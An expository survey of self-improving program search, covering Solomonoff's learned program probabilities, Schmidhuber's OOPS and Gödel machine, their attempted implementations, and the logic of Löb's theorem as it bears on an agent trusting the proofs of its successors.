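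### Solomonoff's updated probabilities

The multiplicative constant in universal search is so large partly because the search gives all programs of the same length the same probability. If it gave the right program a higher probability *p* instead of 2⁻ˡ, it would need about *t*/*p* steps. Solomonoff proposed learning these probabilities from problems the system had already solved.

*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1986) gives the example of a machine learning to do arithmetic. From the input "35, 41, +" it has to produce 76. The solution is a program of three symbols, meaning "first number", "second number" and "add". With seven equally probable symbols to choose from, this program has a probability of 1 in 343. After enough examples, the machine can predict that a program will start with the two numbers, and that "add" will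 follow if the input contains a plus sign. The probability of the right program is then close to 1, so the search finds it almost at once.

Solomonoff's general method for updating the probabilities is compression. After solving a problem, the system looks for a shorter description of all its problems and solutions so far, and spends about as much time on this as it spent on the problem. Sequences of symbols that occur often get short codes, which correspond to high probabilities.

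Compressing a solution's code can greatly shorten the search. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff considers a solution that takes a microsecond to test and has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Finding it would take more than 300 years. If compression halves the length of its code, its probability rises to 10⁻⁸ and the search takes 100 seconds. A teacher can also use the ratio *t*/*p* to judge how hard a known solution will be for the machine to find. Solomonoff called this ratio the "conceptual jump size" and wanted to train the machine on sequences of problems with small jumps.

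Finding a better compression is itself a problem, so the system can use its search on that too. Better probabilities would help it find still better ones, which would be recursive self-improvement. Solomonoff saw no paradox in a machine working on a description of part of itself, since nobody needs to tell the machine what the description is for. But he expected a person to do the compression at first, and in 1986 he had programmed very little of the system. In his later paper, he still planned to have the machine improve its own updating in a second phase. Some recent systems, such as the one in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), get their probabilities for programs from a language model.

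### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

In the maze, what the agent learned from one goal could make the next goal harder to find. In 2002 Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, to benefit from old solutions without this risk. OOPS solves tasks in order, and whenever it finds a program that solves one, it saves the program in memory that nothing can overwrite.

For each new task, OOPS divides its search time in two:

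- Half goes to the program that solved the previous tasks and to longer programs that begin with it. OOPS tests these only on the new task.
- Half goes to completely new programs, which OOPS tests on all the tasks so far.

OOPS can safely test an extended program on the new task alone, because the added instructions never run on the old tasks. It runs each program while writing it, and adds an instruction only when execution reaches the end of the existing code and needs another. On the old tasks, the program finishes before that happens.

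New programs can call frozen ones, or copy them and edit the copies. A new program can also change the probabilities of its own later instructions, so its beginning can alter the search for the rest.

If some program of probability *p*, given the frozen programs available, solves the new task in *t* steps, OOPS needs at most about 8*t*/*p* steps, ignoring hardware-specific overhead. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which can come from splitting its time, repeatedly doubling its time limit, and undoing the changes that each tested program makes to memory. When an old solution is useful, a short new program can call it, and *p* may be far higher than for a program written from scratch. Keeping old solutions slows OOPS only a little if they turn out to be useless.

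### The Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, or more than a billion for 30.

A short program can nevertheless solve the puzzle for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, it calls itself to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then calls itself again to move the other *n* − 1 on top of it.

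OOPS couldn't get beyond three disks within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber therefore trained it first to write *n* 1s followed by *n* 2s, an easier task that also has a recursive solution. Each task had 30 versions, with *n* from 1 to 30. OOPS had 73 instructions to choose from.

| Total time | What OOPS had found |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | A program for one 1 and one 2 |
| About 1 hour | A long, clumsy program that worked up to *n* = 5 |
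| About 7 hours | A new five-instruction program that worked for every *n* |
| More than 1 day | A program for one or two disks |
| About 3 days | A ten-instruction program for any number of disks |
| About 4 days | Solutions to all 60 tasks |

OOPS spent the last day mostly running the finished program on larger stacks. Schmidhuber reports that conventional planning programs tended to fail above 15 disks. These planners searched through sequences of moves, which get longer with every added disk, whereas OOPS searched for a program whose length stays the same.

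The first three of the ten instructions find the frozen program for writing 1s and 2s and raise the probability of every instruction in it. Three of the frozen program's instructions begin a procedure, make it call itself and end it, and solving the puzzle requires all three. The other seven instructions solve the puzzle. Without the change in probabilities, these seven would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The whole program, including the part that makes the change, had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, about 2,000 times higher. Schmidhuber estimated that the training had made the search roughly 1,000 times faster, and that it would otherwise have taken several years.

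However, OOPS found a way to use its training only after Schmidhuber had made finding one likely. Before the search, he raised the probabilities of six instructions, including the one that raises probabilities. If all 73 instructions had started with equal probabilities, his formulas would have given the ten-instruction program a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the seven instructions alone 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. It would then have been quicker to find the seven without using the earlier solution.

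Schmidhuber also chose the training task, and OOPS can't invent easier tasks for itself. A badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. As frozen programs accumulate, their useful parts become harder to find.

Even with good training, each new solution must be a small extension of earlier ones. Schmidhuber calculated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the limits of physics, might need a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. An additional 300-bit program would be out of reach for centuries.

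### Which of the searches change

| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | Nothing in the search | Every program in turn | The answer passes a check | The whole search |
| HSEARCH | The program it runs | Search through all proofs | Proof of correctness and the lowest time bound | The proof search and division of time |
| AIXI(*t*,*l*) | The program that chooses the action | Search through proofs up to a set length | Proof of honest estimates, then the highest estimate | The proof search and the contest |
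| Solomonoff's system | The probabilities of programs | Search for better compression | A shorter description of past problems and solutions | The search procedure |
| OOPS | The stored solutions and the order of search | The programs it tests | Success on the tasks | Frozen programs, division of time and freezing |

A program that OOPS is testing can change the probabilities that determine the search order, but OOPS restores the old ones after the test. The instructions that made this change for the Towers of Hanoi are part of a frozen program, so later programs could reuse them. The experiment doesn't show whether such improvements would build on one another, because the remaining puzzles needed no further search.

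HSEARCH replaces a slow program with a faster one while it works, but it always looks for programs in the same way. Universal search doesn't learn from the problems it solves, so its thousandth problem takes as long as it would have taken as the first. The programs it runs include better search methods, and Hutter used this fact to show that a crude version of universal search is only a constant factor slower than a more refined one. But the crude version never switches to the refined one, and keeps giving it the same tiny share of the time. Schmidhuber objected that Levin's and Hutter's methods can therefore never reduce constants that are typically far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and he designed the Gödel machine so that it could rewrite its own proof search.

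## The Gödel machine

Like Hutter's HSEARCH, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for proofs while it runs, but the software it can rewrite includes its proof search. Schmidhuber published the design in 2003 and revised it in 2006. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he says that it formalizes, in a certain sense, Good's remarks about an intelligence explosion. Unlike Good's machine, the Gödel machine has a rule for accepting rewrites, which requires a proof.

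### A solver and a proof searcher

The machine's initial software has two parts that share the processor. The solver does the work, such as controlling a robot, and can be any existing program. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the software and a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

A few named parts of the memory have special roles:

- *switchprog* holds the candidate rewrite, a program that can overwrite any of the software.
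- *proof* holds the proof under construction.
- *switchbit* stays at 0 until the machine commits itself to running switchprog.
- *time* and *x* hold the clock and the latest input, which the software can read but not set.

HSEARCH goes through proofs in order of length, while the Gödel machine goes through programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A short loop can write a proof with a thousand similar steps, which a search by length would take far too long to reach. The Gödel machine uses a form of universal search, so each proof technique gets time in proportion to its probability.

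A proof technique can fetch an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, delete a theorem to free memory, or replace switchprog with code it has written. The machine stops any technique that attempts an invalid inference.

The Gödel machine can also turn an observation into a theorem, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. If a proof technique requests the value of bits 6 to 9 of the memory at step 7,770,000, the resulting theorem might be that they were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine spends the steps in between reading the clock and checking that the bits will not change while it reads them.

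### How the machine describes itself

The proofs start from six kinds of axioms:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the memory | An addition puts the sum in a certain place |
| Reward | The costs of computing and acting, and the value of inputs | Moving an arm uses energy |
| Environment | What the designer knows or assumes about the world | Reactions that are hard to compute are unlikely |
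| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings | Probabilities add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The memory at the start | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at step 1 |
| Utility | The goal | The highest expected total reward |

The machine can use these axioms to prove statements about its future. One of Schmidhuber's examples is the statement that if certain bits have certain values now, a particular input will arrive within 15,597 steps with probability above 99.8 percent.

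The initial-state axioms have to cover all the software, including the axioms. This looks impossible, since a program a million bits long can't contain a million-bit copy of itself and anything else. But it needs only a way to produce the copy. MIT OpenCourseWare explains the trick with an English instruction to write something twice, the second time in quotes. Applied to "Hello World", it gives: Hello World "Hello World". Applied to its own text, it gives

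Write the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same line again. The words outside the quotes describe an action that uses the words inside twice as data. Von Neumann's automaton also used its description twice, once to build from and once to copy. A program can reproduce its whole text this way, however much else it contains, so it can describe itself completely without an endless series of nested descriptions.

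### The target theorem

Schmidhuber's usual utility function is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r* is the reward at each step and *T* is the last step. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

The machine may run switchprog only after proving a target theorem, which has the form

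*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (switchbit = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means that the state is the same except for the value of switchbit. In words, running switchprog at time *t*₁ has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing to search.

The time *t*₁ has to be slightly in the future, because the world keeps changing while the machine finishes the proof. A routine called check() deals with the delay:

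1. It tests whether the last theorem in the proof is a target theorem.
2. It tests whether enough time remains before *t*₁. If not, it stops.
3. It sets switchbit to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and runs switchprog.

In a relaxed version, the sign is ≥, so the machine may also make changes it can prove are harmless. Schmidhuber's example is an agent whose fridge is empty at 8:00 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It doesn't have time to find the best route or plan the next day, but it may be able to prove that setting off for the shops now is at least as good as continuing to think, and leave the details for later.

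### The Global Optimality Theorem

A machine that adopts the first improvement it finds could miss a better one. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses this worry:

If the axioms are consistent, running a switchprog after proving a target theorem always has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative.

The proof considers what happens if switchbit stays at 0. The present software then keeps running and searching for other rewrites, so the utility of not switching already includes the value of every rewrite the machine would find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false, so Schmidhuber concludes that the machine could not have proved it.

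"Global" optimality here means that a rewrite is better than what the initial searcher would achieve by continuing to search in the time available, as judged by the utility function and the axioms. Suppose the present software is worth 100, the candidate would raise this to 110, and some other rewrite would raise it to 200. If the searcher would find the better rewrite within minutes, waiting is worth nearly 200, so the target theorem is false. If finding it would take longer than the machine's lifetime, waiting is worth only 100 and the machine can switch to the candidate. Global optimality doesn't guarantee that the machine ends up with the best possible program, or that it ever finds a rewrite it can prove useful.

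The assumption of consistency is also too weak, because a consistent but unsound system could prove a false target theorem. Suppose the designer mistakenly writes in the hardware axioms that a division takes one step, when it takes 40. The axioms could still be consistent, but the machine might prove that a rewrite full of divisions is faster, and install it.

The falsehood can even be purely mathematical. If a formal system F is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F plus the false axiom "F is inconsistent" is also consistent.

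Schmidhuber's argument requires that the axioms never prove a false target theorem, which soundness would guarantee. Consistency is enough in one special case, where the machine has a finite lifetime and its axioms are correct and fully determine its future. The machine could then, in principle, calculate both utilities step by step and prove whichever comparison between them is true, and a consistent system can't also prove the opposite.

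A false axiom can also make the system inconsistent later. Suppose one axiom is that a certain input is always 0, and the machine then reads a 1. It records this as a theorem, which contradicts the axiom. The machine could then justify any rewrite. Schmidhuber points out that axioms about probabilities can avoid such contradictions, because an event with a low probability can still happen.

### A rewrite in numbers

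Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof concerns a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines and takes negligible time to install compared with the machine's lifetime. The arithmetic is simpler if the subroutine belongs to the solver.

Suppose the solver does jobs that take 1,000 steps each and earn one unit of reward. One subroutine accounts for 200 of those steps. A new version needs only 100, so each job would take 900. Installing it takes 5 million steps, during which the solver does nothing. If the solver has *L* steps left, the total rewards are

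- without the rewrite: *L* / 1,000
- with the rewrite: (*L* − 5,000,000) / 900

The solver can do the same number of jobs with or without the rewrite when *L*, the number of steps left, is 50 million. With fewer steps left, the rewrite takes more time than it saves. With a billion steps left, the solver can do about 1,105,555 jobs with the rewrite and 1,000,000 without it.

The comparison in the target theorem must also account for the present software continuing to search. Suppose it would find a much better rewrite after another 10 million steps, one that also takes 5 million steps to install and cuts each job to 500 steps. Installing the first rewrite now would delay finding the better one by 5 million steps.

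| What the machine does with a billion steps left | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| Never rewrites itself | 1,000,000 |
| Installs only the first rewrite | 1,105,555 |
| Installs the first rewrite, then the better one | 1,971,111 |
| Waits and installs only the better one | 1,980,000 |

The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, even though the rewrite would easily save more time than it takes to install. It saves enough time for 1,111 extra jobs before the better one arrives, but the 5 million steps spent installing it would have been enough for 10,000 jobs at the later, faster rate. If installation took only 5,000 steps, installing the first rewrite would allow 1,101 more jobs than waiting.

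To prove a target theorem, the machine has to rule out many ways in which the rewrite could do harm:

- The new subroutine must do its job correctly and on time whenever the solver calls it.
- No other code may depend on the old subroutine's length, location or timing.
- The environment must tolerate 5 million steps without any output. A robot that is rolling toward a cliff could not afford this.
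- Waiting must not be better because of something the present search would soon find.
- The rewritten software must not make later changes that cancel the gain.

The machine only needs to prove which total is higher, so it doesn't need the exact number of jobs. But the last two points require it to reason about the results of proof searches, including those of its successor. One objection, based on Löb's theorem, is that the machine may be unable to prove that its successor's proofs are trustworthy.

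### One level instead of many

Schmidhuber's meta-genetic programming needed a separate population of programs for each extra level of improvement, but in the Gödel machine all levels share one measure, utility over the machine's remaining lifetime. A rewrite might make the solver no faster but make the proof searcher better at finding ways to improve itself. Any benefit from this would eventually appear as reward, which the utility function already counts.

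A proof of the target theorem therefore covers a rewrite's effects on later rewrites, on the rewrites those lead to, and so on. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the metalevels into one. The rewrite has to be good for later rewrites taken together, so one of them could still turn out badly if the others more than made up for it.

After the collapse, the machine has only one question to answer, but it can be extremely hard. It is easiest when one argument covers all the levels. For example, if a rewritten routine produces the same outputs sooner, and nothing else depends on its timing, everything that uses it can make the same decisions sooner. This kind of argument doesn't work for a new way of choosing which proofs to try, because the change could lead to an entirely different series of rewrites.

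Measuring utility directly also lets the machine deal with the constants that made HSEARCH impractical. A slow search earns less reward even if it is asymptotically optimal, so the machine can earn more by replacing it with a faster one. The machine also needs to prove only what affects its own reward, so to factor one number, it doesn't need a method that provably factors all of them.

### Changing the axioms and the goal

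A Gödel machine can add a proved theorem to its axioms so that it doesn't have to prove it again. It can also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to the present one. This prevents it from adopting a bogus function that would give it huge rewards for nothing. As in Yudkowsky's seed AI, judging changes by the present goal also protects any mistake in that goal.

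The machine may even delete its proof searcher. In an environment where the best policy is to press a lever forever as quickly as possible, time spent on proofs is wasted. In his paper *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber wrote that such a rewrite can be optimal. The machine has no acceptance rule after the deletion, so the proof justifying the deletion has to cover everything the machine will do afterward.

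The hardware, including the clock and the inputs it supplies, is the only fixed part. Schmidhuber saw no reason why the machine should not also build itself better hardware. In his example, the machine has an expected lifetime of 100 years and spends the first ten building a faster computer. If it earns nothing during that time and its later income is proportional to its speed, the new computer has to be at least 11 percent faster to be worth building.

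### When the machine cannot find a proof

Some target theorems are easy to prove. Suppose the solver is AIXI(*t*,*l*), which must finish an enormous set-up phase before it acts, and the axioms imply that pressing a lever always brings the maximum reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should skip the set-up and press the lever.

Schmidhuber concedes that the machine will ignore useful rewrites whose benefit can't be proved from its axioms, and that in some situations it can't prove any target theorem. He argues that Rice's theorem doesn't restrict the machine to trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns behavior on all possible inputs. A machine with a limited lifetime will meet only a limited number of inputs, and needs to prove only that a change is good for those.

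This answer removes one obstacle but doesn't make the proofs short. A proof that deals separately with every situation the machine might meet could take longer than the machine's lifetime. The machine needs general arguments about its own code, and programmers find such arguments hard to produce for large programs.

Schmidhuber argues that if no provably good rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is true, but engineers often make changes that they have only tested. They can therefore adopt some useful changes that a Gödel machine with the same knowledge would have to reject, but they will also adopt some harmful ones.

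Finding the first proof may take impractically long even when one exists. For example, if the shortest suitable proof technique has 20 instructions, each chosen from 50 equally likely ones, its probability is about 10⁻³⁴. If it runs for 1,000 steps, the search needs around 10³⁷ steps, which would take more than 10²⁰ years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. The machine can make its proof search faster, but only after the original search has found a proof that the change is worthwhile.

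Schmidhuber (2009) wanted the machine to do all the work of improving a program, including the search for proofs. People would still have to write the axioms, and choosing them well could eliminate most of the search. He left open which theorems the axioms should include so that the machine wouldn't have to prove them from scratch.

### Attempts to build one

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine. He and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, then tried to build one. In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), they identified three difficulties with the original design. Its utility function added up rewards over future time steps, which was tricky to program. The target theorem mentioned switchbit but not the program that switchbit would start. It was also unclear how the software should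 store the rewards, the lifetime and its model of the environment.

Their solution was to compare two continuations. A continuation, as in 3-Lisp, represents what a program still has to do. The new target theorem is

*u*(*s*, wait until *t*, then run switchprog) > *u*(*s*, run the scheduler)

where the scheduler is the routine that divides time between the solver and the searcher. Running it means carrying on as usual, including the search for other rewrites. The machine evaluates both sides with its present utility function, even if switchprog would install a different one.

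The machine can look for such a theorem by deriving theorems from the axioms until one has the right form. It can also start with a promising rewrite, perhaps one that uses a standard technique for making code faster, and try to prove before a deadline that the rewrite helps. Combining the two methods gives the "family" of implementations in the title.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggested that programmers could turn any existing problem solver into a Gödel machine with little loss of speed. If the proof searcher takes half the processing time, a computer twice as fast makes up for it. They called the addition harmless but warned that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine toward a poor program. It is harmless only until the first rewrite, after which the machine's performance depends on whether the axioms and utility function are right.

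By 2011 the two had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which a program can inspect and change itself while it runs. They published *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* in 2012. In the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described the resulting system, Sleight. It uses one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states in place of 3-Lisp's infinite tower of interpreters, a design he called a "reflective bungalow".

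Sleight divides computation into tiny blocks and lets a program interrupt itself between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives about 50 million chances per second to inspect or change the running code. A program can easily disable itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

In Steunebrink's view, the problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved, but the reasoning part was much less advanced. He was still encoding a description of how Sleight executes programs, which the machine would need before it could prove anything about its own behavior. He also did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are normally designed to reason about things that do not change, whereas a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running program it has to reason about. He named Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle.

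Steunebrink doubted that someone could program a Gödel machine, run it and wait for it to improve itself. He expected AI systems to need teaching, tests and corrections as they grew, and was also working on AERA, a separate system based on this approach. He had built much of what a program needs to rewrite itself, but the interview contains no report of a machine that had proved a target theorem and acted on it.

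Later researchers have changed the Gödel machine's requirements. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the proof but stores the axioms and the utility function as data that the program can read but not change. Its design is mathematically equivalent to a Gödel machine under those conditions and, like the original, is theoretical.

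## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Before a Gödel machine rewrites its proof searcher, it has to reason about proofs that the new searcher has not found yet. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the current version needs some justification for treating those proofs as correct. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what that justification can be.

### The theorem and its proof

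Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. His theorem applies to any formal system F that can carry out a modest amount of arithmetic, and to any statement C:

If F proves "if F proves C, then C is true", then F proves C.

F therefore can't prove "if F proves C, then C" unless it can already prove C. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows when C is "0 = 1". If F is consistent, it can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. That statement amounts to saying that F is consistent, so a consistent F can't prove its own consistency.

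The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text:

S: If F proves S, then C is true.

F can check proofs mechanically, so whenever it proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable in F. Assume F proves "if F proves C, then C".

1. If F proves S, it proves "if F proves S, then C", because that is what S says.
2. It also proves "F proves S", by checking its own proof. The two together give a proof of C.
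3. F can follow this reasoning itself, so F proves "if F proves S, then F proves C".
4. Combining this with the assumption, F proves "if F proves S, then C".
5. But that is S. So F has proved S, and it can prove that it has.
6. From steps 4 and 5, F proves C.

These steps work for any statement C, true or false, so a system that assumed all its own proofs were right could use them to prove anything.

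### How the obstacle arises

In a 2013 MIRI report, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. They wanted an agent to approve a successor with essentially the same design, which could approve another, and so on without limit. They called this tiling because the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

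Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a formal system F that an action is safe, and is considering building a successor that follows the same rule but searches for proofs faster. By reading the successor's code, the agent can establish that the successor will take only actions that F proves safe. To trust those actions, it also needs to prove, for each one, "if F proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions it can already prove safe, a limitation called the Löbian obstacle.

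The agent could try to check every action the successor might take, but then it would have little use for a successor. Fallenstein and Soares argue, in the abstract reprinted in MIRI's *New report*, that an agent able to predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. The agent therefore has to rely on general reasons for trust.

Weaver (2013) gives a simpler example in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement the machine needs. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, yet it can't conclude that the statement is true. It has to get the full proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

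An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let theory 0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Theory 1 is theory 0 plus axioms stating that whatever theory 0 proves is true, theory 2 adds the same kind of axioms about theory 1, and so on. An agent that uses theory 7 can approve a successor that uses theory 6, which can approve one that uses theory 5. As Fallenstein and Soares point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), this allows seven rewrites. The last successor uses theory 0 and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting from theory 1,000,000 would allow a million rewrites, but each successor would still have to use a weaker theory than its predecessor.

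Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw this difficulty as a gap in the theory of rational agents. An agent willing to act on its own proofs should presumably be willing to let a copy of itself act on the same proofs, but the obvious way to formalize such an agent doesn't allow this. They did not claim that the difficulty would stop anyone from building a self-improving AI.

### The procrastination paradox

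Giving the agent an axiom that its successors' proofs are right makes the system inconsistent, as the six steps above show. Fallenstein and Soares describe a bad decision that such an agent could make.

An agent wants a button to be pressed, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or leave it for the next step, when it will be in exactly the same situation. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

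*Naturalistic trust among AIs* tells a similar story about a mathematician whose proof of a theorem relies on his advisor having proved it. The advisor's proof relied on her own advisor's, and so on without end, so infinitely many people have "proved" a theorem that nobody has really proved. If each person may trust only proofs in a weaker system, as with theories 7 to 0, the chain must end with someone who proves the theorem directly.

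A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agent's argument is just a recursion without a base case. With a deadline, the last version would have to press the button, and the earlier ones could safely rely on it. This is a good diagnosis, and it solves the problem for agents with a known deadline, but it leaves open how much other agents can trust their successors without reintroducing the mistake. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the mistake because it can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button, but the same limitation keeps it from approving harmless rewrites.

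### Sequences that never run out

The 2013 report also describes an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is sound. Theory *n* contains ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom stating that if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever theory *n* + 1 proves is true. An agent using theory 5 can check mechanically that 5 encodes no such proof, and can then trust theory 6. Each successor uses a higher-numbered theory instead of a lower one, so the agent never runs out of successors.

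These theories are consistent if ZFC is, but they are not sound. Löb's argument, applied to the whole sequence, shows that each of them proves ZFC inconsistent. In effect, each theory proves that the sequence must end, which could happen only at a number that encodes a contradiction. An agent using these theories can leave the button for its successors because it wrongly expects one of them to be the last.

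In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) repaired this by requiring each theory to prove only that the next is consistent. All the theories in the new sequence are sound if ZFC is consistent. Consistency is enough for goals such as never destroying the world, provided a computer can simulate that world. Suppose the next theory proved that the world would never be destroyed, but it was destroyed at step 1,000. The theory could also prove that the world was destroyed by simulating the first 1,000 steps, so it would be inconsistent.

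The method doesn't cover a goal such as getting the button pressed eventually, because the agent can't establish in any finite time that the button will never be pressed. However, Fallenstein and Soares showed that the method also works for comparing total rewards, if rewards are limited in size and count for less the later they come. After any number of steps, the agent can then calculate the most that all later rewards could add.

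Logicians had found similar sequences earlier. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with a computable sequence of sound theories that each prove the next consistent, and Albert Visser with an unsound one like that of the 2013 report. For any such computable sequence, ordinary arithmetic can't prove that every theory in it proves the next consistent. Stronger forms of trust are more limited. A theory is 2-consistent if it is compatible with every true statement of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that…", where a program can check the rest. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh found that such sequences can exist if their definitions are too complicated for a program to list them.

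Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, parametric polymorphism, lets every successor use the same system. The system contains an unspecified whole number, κ. Under its extra axioms, if κ is above 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose the goal is to keep the world safe for κ steps. The agent handles the first step, and its successor then acts on a proof that the world will stay safe for κ more steps. The agent can conclude only that the world will stay safe for κ − 1 more steps, but adding the first step brings the total to κ. The successor can reason about its own successor in the same way.

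The drawback is that the agent loses one step of assurance every time it relies on a successor's proof. The method works for a goal that covers a limited period, but for a statement that doesn't mention κ, the agent can use the successor's proof only if it can show that κ is above 0.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method, model polymorphism, in the theorem prover HOL4. Their proof that the logic is sound needs the extra assumption that very large infinite sets exist.

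### Weaker kinds of trust

Weaver added a predicate, "assertible", to arithmetic. A statement is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, which comes close to proving its own soundness. A machine that is allowed to act on assertible statements can therefore accept its assistant's report without checking the proof.

The system avoids contradiction because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. It also gives up the assumption that every statement is either assertible or not. Weaver proved that if the arithmetic the system starts from is sound, it never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. This reassures the people who build the machine, but the machine still can't infer in general that an assertible statement is true.

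Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz (2013) replaced proofs with probabilities, designing a system that can make statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a claim a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or in any narrower range around 0.7. To avoid a contradiction, the rule doesn't extend to exact values. But no practical computer could run the system, and according to Fallenstein and Soares, it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

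Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, can run on a computer, though far too slowly for practical use. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk. It has a form of self-trust. If it conditions on later giving a claim a probability above 90 percent, its current probability for that claim is at least about 90 percent. This property becomes reliable only after enough computation, and a self-improving program might have to make its most important changes before then, when its probabilities can still be almost anything.

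### Does the Gödel machine meet the obstacle?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines in two ways. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent, so it can't trust what the successor will prove. It also has trouble evaluating the option of keeping its present software. If its axioms were inconsistent, that software might later prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one. Suppose a candidate rewrite is worth 110, while keeping the present software is worth 100 if the axioms are consistent but might be worth 200 if they are inconsistent. The machine can't rule out the second case, so it can't prove that switching is better.

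One reply is that the target theorem compares the new software with the old, which removes some of the difficulty. Suppose a rewrite makes the machine use less energy but leaves its behavior and proof search unchanged. Any false theorem that misled the new version would have misled the old one at the same moment. The machine can then prove that the rewrite is better without proving that its axioms are sound.

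The reply works for rewrites of this kind, which Fallenstein and Soares's argument does not rule out. The reply doesn't help much with a faster proof search, which might reach a disastrous rewrite sooner if the axioms are unsound. It also doesn't help if the machine is to build a separate robot of its own design, because there is no old robot to compare the new one with. A Gödel machine might therefore adopt a design for itself but not build a second machine with the same design.

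### Doubts about whether it matters

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in 2014 that AI designs should avoid infinite sets because the universe is finite. Gödel's and Löb's theorems would then not apply, because an agent could in principle answer any question about a finite universe by checking every case. In practice, an agent inside the universe could never check them all, so it would need short, general arguments about its successors, and these could run into the same difficulty. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a related open problem how long the shortest proof of C can be, given a short proof of "if F proves C, then C". The argument for Löb's theorem takes only six steps, so an agent that assumed its own soundness would probably not need very long proofs to reach a contradiction.

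A more common doubt is that real AI systems will rely on evidence, as people do, and won't need proofs about their successors. Fallenstein and Soares concede in MIRI's abstract that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning about a smarter successor. They also expected a self-improving AI to use formal logic when it needed to be very confident of a property of its code. Such confidence could matter if the AI changes itself often. If each change has a one in a million chance of ruining its goals, a billion changes would include about a thousand ruinous ones on average.

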